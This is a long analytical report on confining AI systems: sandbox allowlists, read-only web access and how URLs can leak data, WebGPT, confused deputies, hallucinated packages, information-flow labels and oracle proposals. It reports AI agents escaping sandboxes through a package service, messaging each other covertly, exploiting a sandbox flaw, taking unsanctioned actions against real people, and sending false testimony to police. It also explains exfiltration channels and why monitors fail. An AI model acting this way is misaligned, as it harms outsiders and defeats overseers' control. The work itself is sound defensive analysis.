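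The sandbox's rules permitted one destination, a package service inside OpenAI's own network. The service had far wider access than the sandbox did, and it had flaws that its maker did not yet know about. In Miller's terms, the agents had permission to use the service, and the service's permissions and flaws gave them authority over much more. OpenAI had confined the agents but trusted the service they called. Lampson's transitivity rule allows this only if the service deserves that trust.

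OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July after an outage, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access through it. Artifactory could also store files, and agents that were supposed to work separately used it to leave one another messages. A single entry on the allowlist had therefore given them a package mirror, shared storage and a route to the internet.

The settings that ChatGPT listed for Willison in January also mentioned Artifactory. OpenAI says that the July events did not affect customer data or how its products worked, so there is no sign that ChatGPT's container had the same trouble. But a developer can learn very little from an allowlist entry without knowing what the service behind it can connect to, who else can write to it, and what somebody who took control of it could reach with its credentials.

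### What a system loses without tools

Cutting connections also makes AI systems less capable. Anthropic's system card gives scores with and without tools on three tests. All the scores come from the same model, since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards.

| Test | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions in dozens of subjects) | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
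| ArXivMath (49 problems from recent mathematical research) | 91.33% | 93.88% | 2.55 |
| Chartography (100 tasks on specialized charts) | 42.6% | 86.2% | 43.6 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, tools including web search, page fetching and code execution added about four points in total. This probably understates how useful the web is in ordinary use, because the exam's questions can't be answered with a quick search and Anthropic had blocked the pages most likely to help. Web access would make a much larger difference for a question about today's weather. The gain in mathematics was even smaller. The model attempted each problem four times and, with tools, gave five more correct answers out of 196.

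Tools doubled the model's score on the charts. The model had a container with the image and some standard software libraries, and a tool for cropping the image. Neither requires the internet. A company that wants its system to read charts could therefore keep nearly all of this benefit on a machine with no outside connection, but would lose it under a rule against all tools.

Two other Claude models gained more from tools than Fable 5.1 did. Claude Fable 5 improved by 6.0 points on the exam and 47.6 on the charts, and Claude Opus 5 by 7.0 and 53.4. Both had scored lower than Fable 5.1 without tools, so a stronger model may be able to do some of what a weaker one needs a program for without one. Three models from one company are not enough to establish a trend, and all three still score much lower on the charts without tools.

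Some work is impossible without tools, and paired scores can't measure that. Terminal-Bench 4.0 contains 66 engineering and scientific tasks at a command line, of which Fable 5.1 completed 55.8% on average. A model that cannot run commands would complete none. ProgramBench is more useful for judging the effect of disconnection alone. The agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write new code that behaves the same way, without using the internet. Fable 5.1's versions passed 87.6% of the hidden checks across 166 tasks. Anthropic gives no score with internet access, so it is unknown how much the missing connection affected the result, but an offline agent can evidently do demanding software work when it has the materials it needs.

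### Full disconnection or a few guarded connections

The July incident is the best argument for cutting every connection that can be cut. A guarded connection is only as safe as the software that guards it, and the most capable models can now find flaws in that software that its makers missed. Checking that a machine has no route out is also easier than checking that a proxy handles every possible request correctly. OpenAI responded to the incident by building more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access further.

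A developer can reduce the drawbacks of restricting network access by installing the necessary packages before the agent starts work, which is roughly what OpenAI does by default with Codex's cloud tasks. Sandlock allows this within a single job by withdrawing network access when installation ends and the untrusted code begins to run.

Wang and Zheng nevertheless regard network access as essential for agents on programmers' machines, because these agents have to contact models, package registries and documentation sites. An agent decides what to run as it works, so nobody can list in advance every package it will need. A machine without connections also misses security updates. People also tend to find ways to bring in what they want, as ChatGPT's early users did by uploading packages, and this material skips any filter a proxy would have applied.

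Wang and Zheng instead propose dividing a job into stages with different restrictions. A stage that reads untrusted documents gets no network, and a stage with network access never sees the documents. Dividing work this way adds little delay, since a Sandlock sandbox starts in about 6 milliseconds on their machine, against about 300 for Docker, a widely used container system. They assume, however, that the kernel and the supervisor have no flaws an agent could exploit. That assumption is reasonable for a careless agent or clumsy malware, but poor for a model being tested on its ability to break into computers. Such flaws matter even without a network connection, because a sandbox also has to keep the agent away from the rest of the machine. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident the company rated low in severity.

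Full disconnection seems to me clearly better for tests of dangerous abilities with the usual safeguards removed, even if some tasks then fail because a package is missing. An everyday coding assistant is more likely to make mistakes or follow planted instructions than to attack its own proxy, so a few guarded connections are a sensible compromise. The package mirror can be one of them if it holds a fixed set of files, accepts none from the agent and has no internet connection of its own. Someone then has to add new packages by hand.

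## Reading the web without writing to it

Read-only access lets an agent fetch information but not change anything. A proxy can enforce this on the web by reading each request, allowing the agent to fetch pages and stopping it from submitting anything. This seems a sensible compromise between no internet access and unrestricted access. The agent can look up today's weather or check a library's documentation, but it cannot delete a database, place an order or post a comment. However, to read a page, the agent must still send a message to the computer that holds it.

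### What a request carries

Most web servers log the address in every request they receive. A site's owner can therefore read any text that an agent puts into an address on that site, even if no page exists at that address.

The standard for HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use, calls some methods "safe", including GET (fetch) but not POST (submit). A method is safe in this sense if the program sending the request is not asking for a change and does not expect one, but the server may make one anyway. For example, the standard mentions servers that charge an advertiser whenever somebody follows an advertisement. It also tells site owners not to let GET requests trigger actions such as deletion, but each site has to follow that rule for itself, and some have not. In 2005 Google released a program that sped up browsing by fetching links before the user clicked them. On some sites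 it deleted people's work, because the "delete" buttons were ordinary links.

A developer who permits only GET relies on every site the agent visits to follow the convention that GET requests only retrieve data. Forms complicate this because whoever builds a form chooses its method, and GET is the default. GET is right for a search box, but a carelessly built sign-up form may use it too, and a proxy that checked only the method would treat the submission as a page view.

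Even if every site behaved perfectly, the address would still carry information out. Suppose an agent may write addresses of up to 2,000 characters, each drawn from 64 symbols (the letters in both cases, the ten digits and two punctuation marks). One choice among 64 symbols carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so a single address can carry

2,000 × 6 = 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes.

One request has room for about 250 words of plain English or 46 secret keys of 256 bits each, which is very little compared with a large model's weights. Sending out a terabyte this way would take about 667 million requests, or more than two years at ten requests a second. Read-only access is therefore a fairly good barrier to the theft of weights, at least if somebody is counting the requests, but it does little to prevent the theft of a password or a patient's record.

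A request carries much less information if the agent cannot compose the address itself. On a page with 100 links, the choice of which one to follow carries at most about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100). Limiting a tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, as ChatGPT's download tool does, has this benefit.

### WebGPT

In 2002 Yudkowsky counted "input-only access" to the internet as an obvious way for a real AI to escape, but the point stayed hypothetical for almost twenty years. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) then described a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to answer questions by browsing the live web.

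At each step the model received a written summary of where it was, including the question and the text of the current page, and replied with one command. It could send a query to the search engine Bing, follow a link on the page, look for a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. The software ignored anything else the model wrote. It had no command for typing in an address or filling in a form. When it finished browsing, the model wrote an answer supported by the passages it had quoted. It had learned the commands from about 6,000 recorded examples of people using the same browser. Human judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Browsing also had a safety purpose, since people find it much easier to check a claim against a quoted source than from scratch.

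The paper's short section on the risks of live access gives the example of a model that can use forms and edits Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. The model could learn to do this without a human demonstrating it first. If it happened to make such an edit during reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, the training would probably make it more likely to do so again.

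Nakano and colleagues nevertheless judged the risk from WebGPT "very low" because it could only run searches and follow existing links, so it could not directly edit Wikipedia. A capable enough system might use those limited powers to gain wider ones, but WebGPT seemed to them far too weak to do so. They added that as models improved, developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof before connecting them to the web, even during training.

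The first reason depends on the browser, so it also holds for stronger models, with two qualifications. Some existing links do trigger actions, as Google's users found out. Search queries are also free text, so the model could send out a good deal of information, though it went to Microsoft, which runs Bing, rather than to a site the model chose. The second reason depends on the model, so it was bound to stop holding as models grew stronger.

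Critics in online discussions of AI safety objected to WebGPT as a precedent. Some of them agreed that no box would hold a steadily improving AI for long, but thought a good one might delay its escape by months or even years, and that this alone made it worthwhile to keep AI systems off the internet. Critics also complained that nobody was pressing AI companies to confine their systems, or even to publish which requests a system could make and how the companies knew that nothing could leak. One participant asked whether an AI that can send GET requests is already out of the box. But many people who worried about advanced AI had stopped expecting much from containment and had turned to making systems that would not want to escape. WebGPT was too weak to test the critics' fears, so it could not settle the dispute. Companies later gave much stronger models much wider access.

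### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* on 4 August 2026, describing what it had learned in July from one of its cybersecurity tests. Agents in the test had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to the report, AISI had deliberately connected them to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to see what a model could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. The agents needed the connection to download tools, which is a form of reading, but it also let them write to the internet.

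AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, spread across ten runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox, and none needed to, because the sandbox already had an open route to the outside.

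Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, and these figures should not be read as rates.

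The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July because of unusual outgoing traffic and stopped every run within about an hour. But the team's general network monitoring could detect the activity only after the agents had acted, and AISI had no monitor watching the test itself. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detection after the fact would not be enough.

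AISI also conceded that it had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Nakano and colleagues had called for this kind of reassessment in 2021. After an institution connects one generation of models to the internet, nothing naturally prompts it to reconsider when the next generation arrives, unless its procedures require a review.

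AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and was ready to resume most of its evaluation work around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI also now monitors runs in real time and has reconsidered how it designs tests, on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

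### Real forms on real sites

The agents in AISI's test had an unrestricted connection and a task that involved hacking. On 9 October Anthropic described smaller incidents involving Claude in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic says that in one group of cases Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others it ran commands on a server with a basic flaw, reached data that required a fee or an access token, or got around limits on its tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic reports minimal real-world effects and considers the behaviour much less severe than the incidents it disclosed in July and September.

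One case shows what "minimal" can include. *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, sent the Philadelphia police false testimony about an unsolved murder during a test, and that this came to light only two months later. The argument about WebGPT had focused on whether a model was clever enough to turn limited access into something more, but a model that can operate a form can send false information to a real office without that cleverness.

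Reading is hardest to distinguish from writing when a site uses forms. An agent often has to fill one in to find information, for instance when searching a public register. A proxy can detect that the agent is submitting text, but it often cannot determine whether the site will return a page of results or forward the text to an official. Blocking every form would make many public records unreachable, while permitting them all would let the agent write to anyone who has a contact page.

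Anthropic took the simplest option and cut live web access from its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Access will stay off until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). This goes well beyond its August policy, which made disconnection the default only for cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had offered to work out case by case whether outside testers who needed the internet could reliably detect and stop a run that left its declared scope.

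### Substitutes for the live web

To test whether a model can research a question, developers still have to give it something to search. This can be a stored copy of part of the web, a search engine over a fixed collection of documents, or the live web with a check on each request.

| Substitute | What still gets out | How current it is | How realistic it leaves a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of websites | Nothing, if the developer hosts the copy | As old as the copy | Pages look right, but most forms, logins and missing pages fail |
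| Search over a fixed index | Nothing if the developer runs the search; every query if another company does | As old as the index | Good for finding facts, poor for tasks that involve using a site |
| Reviewed requests | Whatever the reviewer approves | Current | Real sites, with delays and refusals |

When an agent browses a frozen copy of the web, its requests travel only between two of the developer's own machines. The copy can be large: Common Crawl, a non-profit, has for years published copies of billions of pages. A frozen copy also makes tests fairer in one respect, because a model tested next year will see the same web as one tested today. A copy made before Humanity's Last Exam came out would also contain none of the pages that Anthropic had to block. The drawback is that the copy goes out of date, which matters little for a question about medieval history but makes a question about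 this morning's share prices impossible to answer. Any instructions that somebody planted in a page before it was copied will still be there, although an agent that obeys them has no live site to send anything to.

A fixed index is cheaper to build and is often sufficient for answering questions. WebGPT could have kept the same commands and used a stored collection instead of Bing, so its queries would never have left OpenAI. But it would have lost the up-to-date answers its designers wanted from live access. An index also removes most of what an agent has to handle on the web, such as confusing menus and broken links, because it supplies the relevant passages directly. A good score may therefore not predict how well the agent performs on real sites.

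Reviewing each request lets an AI system read the current web, but the protection depends on the reviewer. A person reading a 2,000-character address usually cannot tell whether a long run of letters and digits is a harmless reference number or part of a stolen file, and approval fatigue makes this worse over hundreds of requests. A program doesn't get tired, and the classifier that Anthropic built in August blocks a suspicious action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. But it looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access, which is easier than judging whether an ordinary-looking page request is harmless.

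A reviewer's job is much easier if the agent can only choose pages from a list. With 1,000 approved pages, each choice carries at most about 10 bits, compared with 12,000 for an address the agent writes itself. A hundred choices could still carry about 1,000 bits, so the developer also has to limit the number of requests. Opening a listed page must also change nothing, which a person can check once for 1,000 pages but not for the whole web.

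### How realistic a test has to be

All these substitutes have a serious drawback for evaluators, which is that they make tests less realistic. AISI tests models to find out what an attacker could do with them, and an attacker has the internet. If a model fails offline because it lacks a tool that anyone could have downloaded, the test will understate the danger, and a government may take too few precautions. AISI still intends to keep its tests realistic, using finer controls on what its agents can reach.

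An agent can still have much of what it would use from the web without a connection. A tester can copy common hacking tools and their documentation into the sandbox beforehand, much as a package mirror supplies software libraries. The agent will lack anything the tester didn't foresee it needing. To estimate how much this matters, the tester can find the runs that failed because something available online was missing, add it, and run the test again. This is slower than opening a connection, but people outside the test don't have to deal with the agent in the meantime.

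Realism can also mean that the model believes its actions have real consequences, so that it behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Live access seems to contribute less to this belief than one might expect. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the evaluation from the AISI incident as a simulation. In the simulation, as in the original incident, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. The people in the original incident were real, so live access had evidently not convinced the model that it was dealing with the real world.

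The simulation also brought out much of the behaviour that had worried AISI. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people, and other companies' models gave similar results. This suggests that researchers can study some of this behaviour without a live connection. It cannot show that simulations catch everything, since the researchers knew from the incident what to look for. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a flaw in the model even when its reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, any bad behaviour offline could be dismissed whenever the model concluded that no real people were involved.

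Possible harm to people who never agreed to take part is another reason to disconnect hacking tests from the internet. The choice is harder for ordinary browsing agents, because their users will give them the live web. Anthropic also discovered the misused forms because its models had been working on real sites. If developers test such agents only on saved pages whose forms don't work, customers may be the first to find the next such mistake. A better replica would have working forms that accept whatever the agent enters, record it for the tester and send it nowhere. But someone has to build those forms site by site, so the replica will cover only a small part of the web.

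## Programs and machines that act on an AI system's text

An AI system without tools or an internet connection can still move money or machinery if another program acts on its text. Suppose the online shop sends every customer complaint to a model that has no tools and asks for a one-line reply, such as "refund 40 euros" or "no refund". A payment program parses the reply by picking out the word "refund" and the amount. It then uses its own permission to pay the customer 40 euros from the shop's account.

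This works the same way as a tool call, except that nobody has called the payment program a tool. It is not on any list the developer sends to the model, and another department may have added it months after the developer took the model's tools away. If the program pays automatically, the shop should still count it as a tool.

### The confused deputy

A program can use its access rights to do damage on behalf of someone who lacks those rights, even if every part works as designed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes such an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, recorded usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named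 the file in SYSX that held Tymshare's billing records. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so it overwrote the records with debugging output.

The compiler had rights from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, but it could not specify which set it was using when it opened a file. Hardy found no good way to fix this with extra checks. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere, and someone would have had to update a list of forbidden files whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two sets of rights, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user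 with no right to the billing records could not name them as the output file.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses the problem with a set R of permitted pairs. A confused deputy occurs when an agent gives a user access to a target for which

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R.

In its example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks for everyone's salary from an agent that may open it. The condition is too broad to identify misuse by itself, because Tymshare's compiler also met it whenever properly updating the statistics file, which users were not supposed to change either. But the condition does identify the programs that need a closer look.

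When a program acts on a model's text, the text has the same role as the file name that the user typed. A build system may have permission to publish the software it assembles from source code. A trading program can place orders, and a second AI agent may have access to a company's accounts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case with two agents. A user asks a coordinating agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains planted text that requests a payment. The coordinating agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was only to read. The finance agent calls the payment service with valid credentials, and the service pays. The service can check which agent is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

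This is harder to prevent than Tymshare's accident, partly because the request is hidden in ordinary content and partly because a language model's decisions are not fully predictable. Hardy's remedy would work only if the finance agent had no standing right to pay and had to receive permission with each job. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) takes a similar approach in a chain of four agents, using signed tokens tied to a particular task and a separate check on what policy allows.

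### The false tweet of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. No AI system was involved. The tweet could not place trades itself, but the stock market fell because people and programs with permission to trade reacted to it.

Baldauf and Mollner (2016), in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, studied the episode with data from the Toronto Stock Exchange. The tweet appeared at 13:07:50 New York time. In just over two minutes, a fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about 0.95%. An Associated Press writer announced the hack at 13:10:02, and the fund's price recovered about as fast as it had fallen. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* puts the index's temporary loss at $136.5 billion. The index ended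 the day up 1.04%, according to The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos*.

Nobody has established whether a person or a program sold first after the tweet. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, a report for the Wall Street Journal, blames a program that searched news sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". Regulators had not identified the firm behind it. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, reports that Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, concluded that people had made the first trades. Hunsader found that the first high-frequency trading firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most trading algorithms respond within milliseconds.

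These accounts differ less than they seem to. Rogow suggests that a small firm with a simple program could have started the fall, and such a program might well have been slower than those of the big trading firms. Both accounts also say that automated traders probably worsened the fall once it had begun. Some firms' programs avoided the crash by checking the tweet against other evidence, such as reports from other verified sources, and stopping trading when they found no confirmation.

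The recovery did not help anyone who had sold near the bottom. Baldauf and Mollner also found that faster traders cancelled their outdated offers in time, so slower traders made more of the unprofitable trades.

### Invented package names

Package installers such as pip also act on short pieces of text, fetching whatever package has the name someone types. Language models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can publish harmful code under one of those names. Anyone who then follows the model's suggestion will install that code, even if the model has no tools.

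Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invented package names. They gave 16 models programming questions from the website Stack Overflow, along with tasks that another model had written from the descriptions of popular packages. All 16 models wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript, for a total of 576,000 code samples. The researchers collected package names from the install commands in the samples and by asking each model which packages its code or the task required. They then checked each name against lists of the packages that existed in January 2024.

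Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open-source models. To test whether these errors were random, the researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name appeared every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. The repeated names are the ones useful to an attacker, who can find them in advance by asking the same model similar questions.

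These results are now mainly historical, but the problem remains. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts in April 2026 on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names mentioned did not exist. DeepSeek's model, the only one with openly available weights, was at 4.8%, so the large gap between commercial and open models had disappeared, at least among strong models. Error rates are still high among weaker ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended did not exist. Giving the models retrieved reference material reduced this to 11.5%.

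All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' products. Few attackers seem to have done this so far. About six months later, 25 of the 2,282 invented names had been registered, and at least one of the packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers also register such names to protect them.

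A package name invented by an AI system can be copied many times before a program runs it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, traced one such name to October 2025, when somebody published 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents. At least two told agents to run a package that did not exist. The instruction had spread to 237 code repositories by January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name with an empty package. After the first day, the package was downloaded between one and four times a day. Eriksen plausibly attributes these downloads to agents following the instructions, but download counts don't identify who or what made the requests.

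Limiting the installer to a mirror with a fixed set of reviewed packages solves the problem, because the installer won't find the invented name there. Checking that a package exists is not enough, since the attacker's package exists too.

### Laboratory robots and other machines

Many machines take text or code as input. Milling machines and 3D printers follow text files that list their movements, some drones fly routes from files of coordinates, and the controllers for pumps and conveyor belts repeat programs that engineers load into them. An AI system can affect these machines without being connected to them, by writing a file that a person or another program loads.

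Informal arrangements like these often leave it unclear what the text may make the machine do, but an explicit interface can define this in advance. Forlini (2026) reported on 27 August 2026 that Anthropic had released a research preview of one, the Model Hardware Standard (MHS). It is a specification for drivers, the software that translates between a computer and a device. Anthropic describes two basic kinds of command, "read" (for instance, to get a temperature) and "write" (for instance, to set one). Users describe the device to the driver in ordinary language, including facts its code may not reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver then produces a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

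Because the two commands are separate, a laboratory could let an agent read every thermometer without letting it set any temperature. Reading and acting are less cleanly separated on the web, where a request to fetch a page may also change something. The safety limits give less complete protection, since a maximum temperature can keep an agent from overheating a device, but a permitted temperature may still ruin a sample. Users can also have an agent interview them to produce the description, so an AI system may help write the limits that later apply to it. Someone who knows the machine should check those limits.

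An agent can also write a script that chains commands for several devices, so that the devices operate without further decisions from the agent. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, watched the beam through a camera and repeated this until it understood how the laser responded. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. Disconnecting Claude after that would not stop the script from moving the laser.

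Anthropic says that Claude's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to guide Claude to see that foam in protein samples was causing errors it had mistaken for software bugs. Limiting what a device may do would not catch that kind of mistake, since every command could be within the limit and still be wrong for the experiment.

### Assessing each program

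To find out what a text-only system can affect, a developer can list the programs that receive its text and check whether each one treats the text as data or as instructions, whose permissions it acts with, and whether anyone can undo its effects.

| What receives the text | Data or instructions | Whose rights | Can anyone undo the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation log | Data | The chat application's | Yes, by deleting the entry |
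| Shop's payment program | Data that selects a payment | The shop's | Only by recovering the money |
| Trading program | Data that can trigger an order | The trading firm's | The firm can trade back, but perhaps at a worse price |
| Package installer | Instructions, once the package's code runs | The user's or the build system's | Deleting the package does not bring back stolen data |
| Finance agent | Possibly either, since a model may follow instructions it finds in data | The company's | Only by recovering the money |
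| Device with an MHS driver | Commands within set limits | The laboratory's | A setting, yes; a ruined sample, no |

Text can cause harm even when a program treats it only as data. The news services that fed trading programs in 2013 scored words as positive or negative, and the programs used the total to help decide whether to sell. The text could therefore affect trades even though the programs never executed it as a command. For a program like this, the developer should ask how many different effects the text can have and how bad the worst one is. If the shop's payment program refuses any refund above 50 euros and handles at most 200 complaints a day, the model can cost the shop no more than 10,000 euros a day through refunds.

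A program may also act on text that its developer thinks it only displays. If a chat application automatically loads any image linked in a reply, it sends a request to an address the model wrote when it shows the reply. The model can then send information out through the user's connection, even though it has no tool for doing so.

A program's rights are usually the easiest thing to change. A sensible rule is that a program acting automatically on a model's text should have only the rights the developer would give the model directly. For example, a build system that installs whatever packages a model names should not also have the keys for publishing the company's software.

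### Tracking where text came from

A program can apply different rules to text from different sources only if it knows the source when it acts, and the labels used in information-flow control can tell it. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, built a command line for AI agents that labels every file and web response in two ways: whether it is trusted, and who may read it. When a command uses several inputs, its output gets the strictest combination of their labels. One untrusted input makes the output untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one file and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both:

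{Ana, Ben, Cleo} ∩ {Ben, Cleo, Dev} = {Ben, Cleo}.

In one example, a user asks an agent to compare a confidential design with published research. A paper from the web contains planted instructions to install a package that would send the design to an attacker. After the agent reads the paper, FLOWSH treats the agent's commands as untrusted. These commands can still write ordinary files in the working folder, but they need the user's approval to change protected files or send the design to anyone not allowed to read it.

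FLOWSH handles effects differently depending on whether it can undo them. It holds changes to files in a temporary layer until a command finishes, then applies or discards them. It cannot undo a network request, so a proxy checks each one before sending it, including requests that only fetch a page.

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, running each three times. They compared it with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. With FLOWSH, approval requests fell from 6.7 to 1.2 per completed task, and the completion rate fell from 96.1% to 88.2%. They also tested attacks when nobody was available to approve actions, assuming that planted text gave the attacker full control of the model's output. All 51 attacks succeeded in the permissive sandbox, which allowed every action in this test, and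 none of 40 succeeded against FLOWSH. Without approvals, FLOWSH completed 58.8% of the ordinary tasks.

The approver in these tests always made the right decision. Real users are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that people approve about 93% of Claude Code's requests. Fewer requests may reduce approval fatigue, but the researchers have not tested whether people make better decisions with FLOWSH.

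The labels are also fairly crude. FLOWSH counts a file as an input as soon as a command opens it, even if the command reads nothing, so it sometimes blocks harmless actions. It gives every response from a website the same label, although a site such as GitHub carries material from millions of people. In the tests, it labelled package registries as trusted. If an agent working only with trusted files invented a package name that an attacker had registered, FLOWSH would label the attacker's code as trusted, and under the same settings that code could send out confidential data. A stricter setting would block the data from leaving but lead to more approval requests.

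A more basic limitation is that FLOWSH depends on the model itself being trustworthy. It tracks whether outside text may have influenced a command, which protects a well-meaning agent from planted instructions. A developer worried that the model is misaligned would have to label everything it writes as untrusted, and almost every consequential action would then need approval. Kim and colleagues tested a cruder system that gives some idea of how much an agent could do without those approvals. It treated the output of every command as untrusted and asked for approval each time the agent wanted to run one. With nobody to approve the commands, the agent completed 35.3% of the office tasks.

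Labels are also useful only where programs preserve and act on them. FLOWSH stores them with the files on one computer. In the invoice example, the coordinating agent would have to pass the "untrusted" label to the finance agent, and the payment service would have to refuse payments that carried it. If a person reads the text on a screen and types it into another machine, the label is lost.

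## Advice to people who then act

An AI system without tools affects the world mostly through people, so proposals to confine such systems rely on people to decide which answers to act on. Engineers cannot inspect a reader to find out how they will treat a model's text, as they can with a program.

### The oracle proposal

In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed the oracle, an AI that is only allowed to answer questions. Engineers would isolate the computer, and people would ask it questions and decide what to do with the answers. The oracle might be far more intelligent than its users, who could benefit from its discoveries without putting it in charge of anything. The three philosophers concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

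The central difficulty is that a system's answers influence its users, since no useful system can satisfy noninterference toward them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, list several ways an oracle might gain more control through its answers, including feigned benevolence, bribery and blackmail. An answer might also have side effects that lead to the oracle's release much later, without its user's agreement.

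In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that asking an AI to invent a new technology already gives it a very wide channel of influence. They imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice. To build what it designs, Alice has to carry out many steps she doesn't fully understand, so the AI acts through her even if she is immune to persuasion. They conclude that a box stops being safe as soon as it lets out anything useful.

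That conclusion is strongest for inventions that nobody can check. But useful answers vary enormously in how much information they can contain. A ten-megabyte blueprint contains 80 million bits, while a choice among eight drugs that regulators have already approved contains three bits. An oracle that only makes such choices could still do harm, but it could not hide an unknown mechanism in the drug.

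An answer can affect the world in at least three ways. In the online shop, the owner might ask how to speed up the checkout page and follow the chatbot's correct instructions. The chatbot might persuade the owner to accept a supplier they had rejected. Or it might forecast that a toy will sell out by Friday, and customers might rush to buy the toy after the owner puts the forecast on the website. Everything the chatbot wrote could be true in all three cases, so a check for false statements would not stop any of them.

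### Correct advice in inexperienced hands

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much an AI system's advice helps people with an unfamiliar machine. Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each a four-legged robot. Only one team could use Claude. Both had a day to make the robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own software, and finally without a person steering it. The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks. The other team finished six and took about twice as long on the tasks both completed.

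Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The web offers several methods for this, along with some wrong information. That information led the team without Claude to discard the easiest method until the organizers gave them a hint. That team was faster at some other tasks, including writing a program to steer the robot. This was a single experiment with two small teams. The participants used Claude every day at work, so half of them had just lost a familiar tool.

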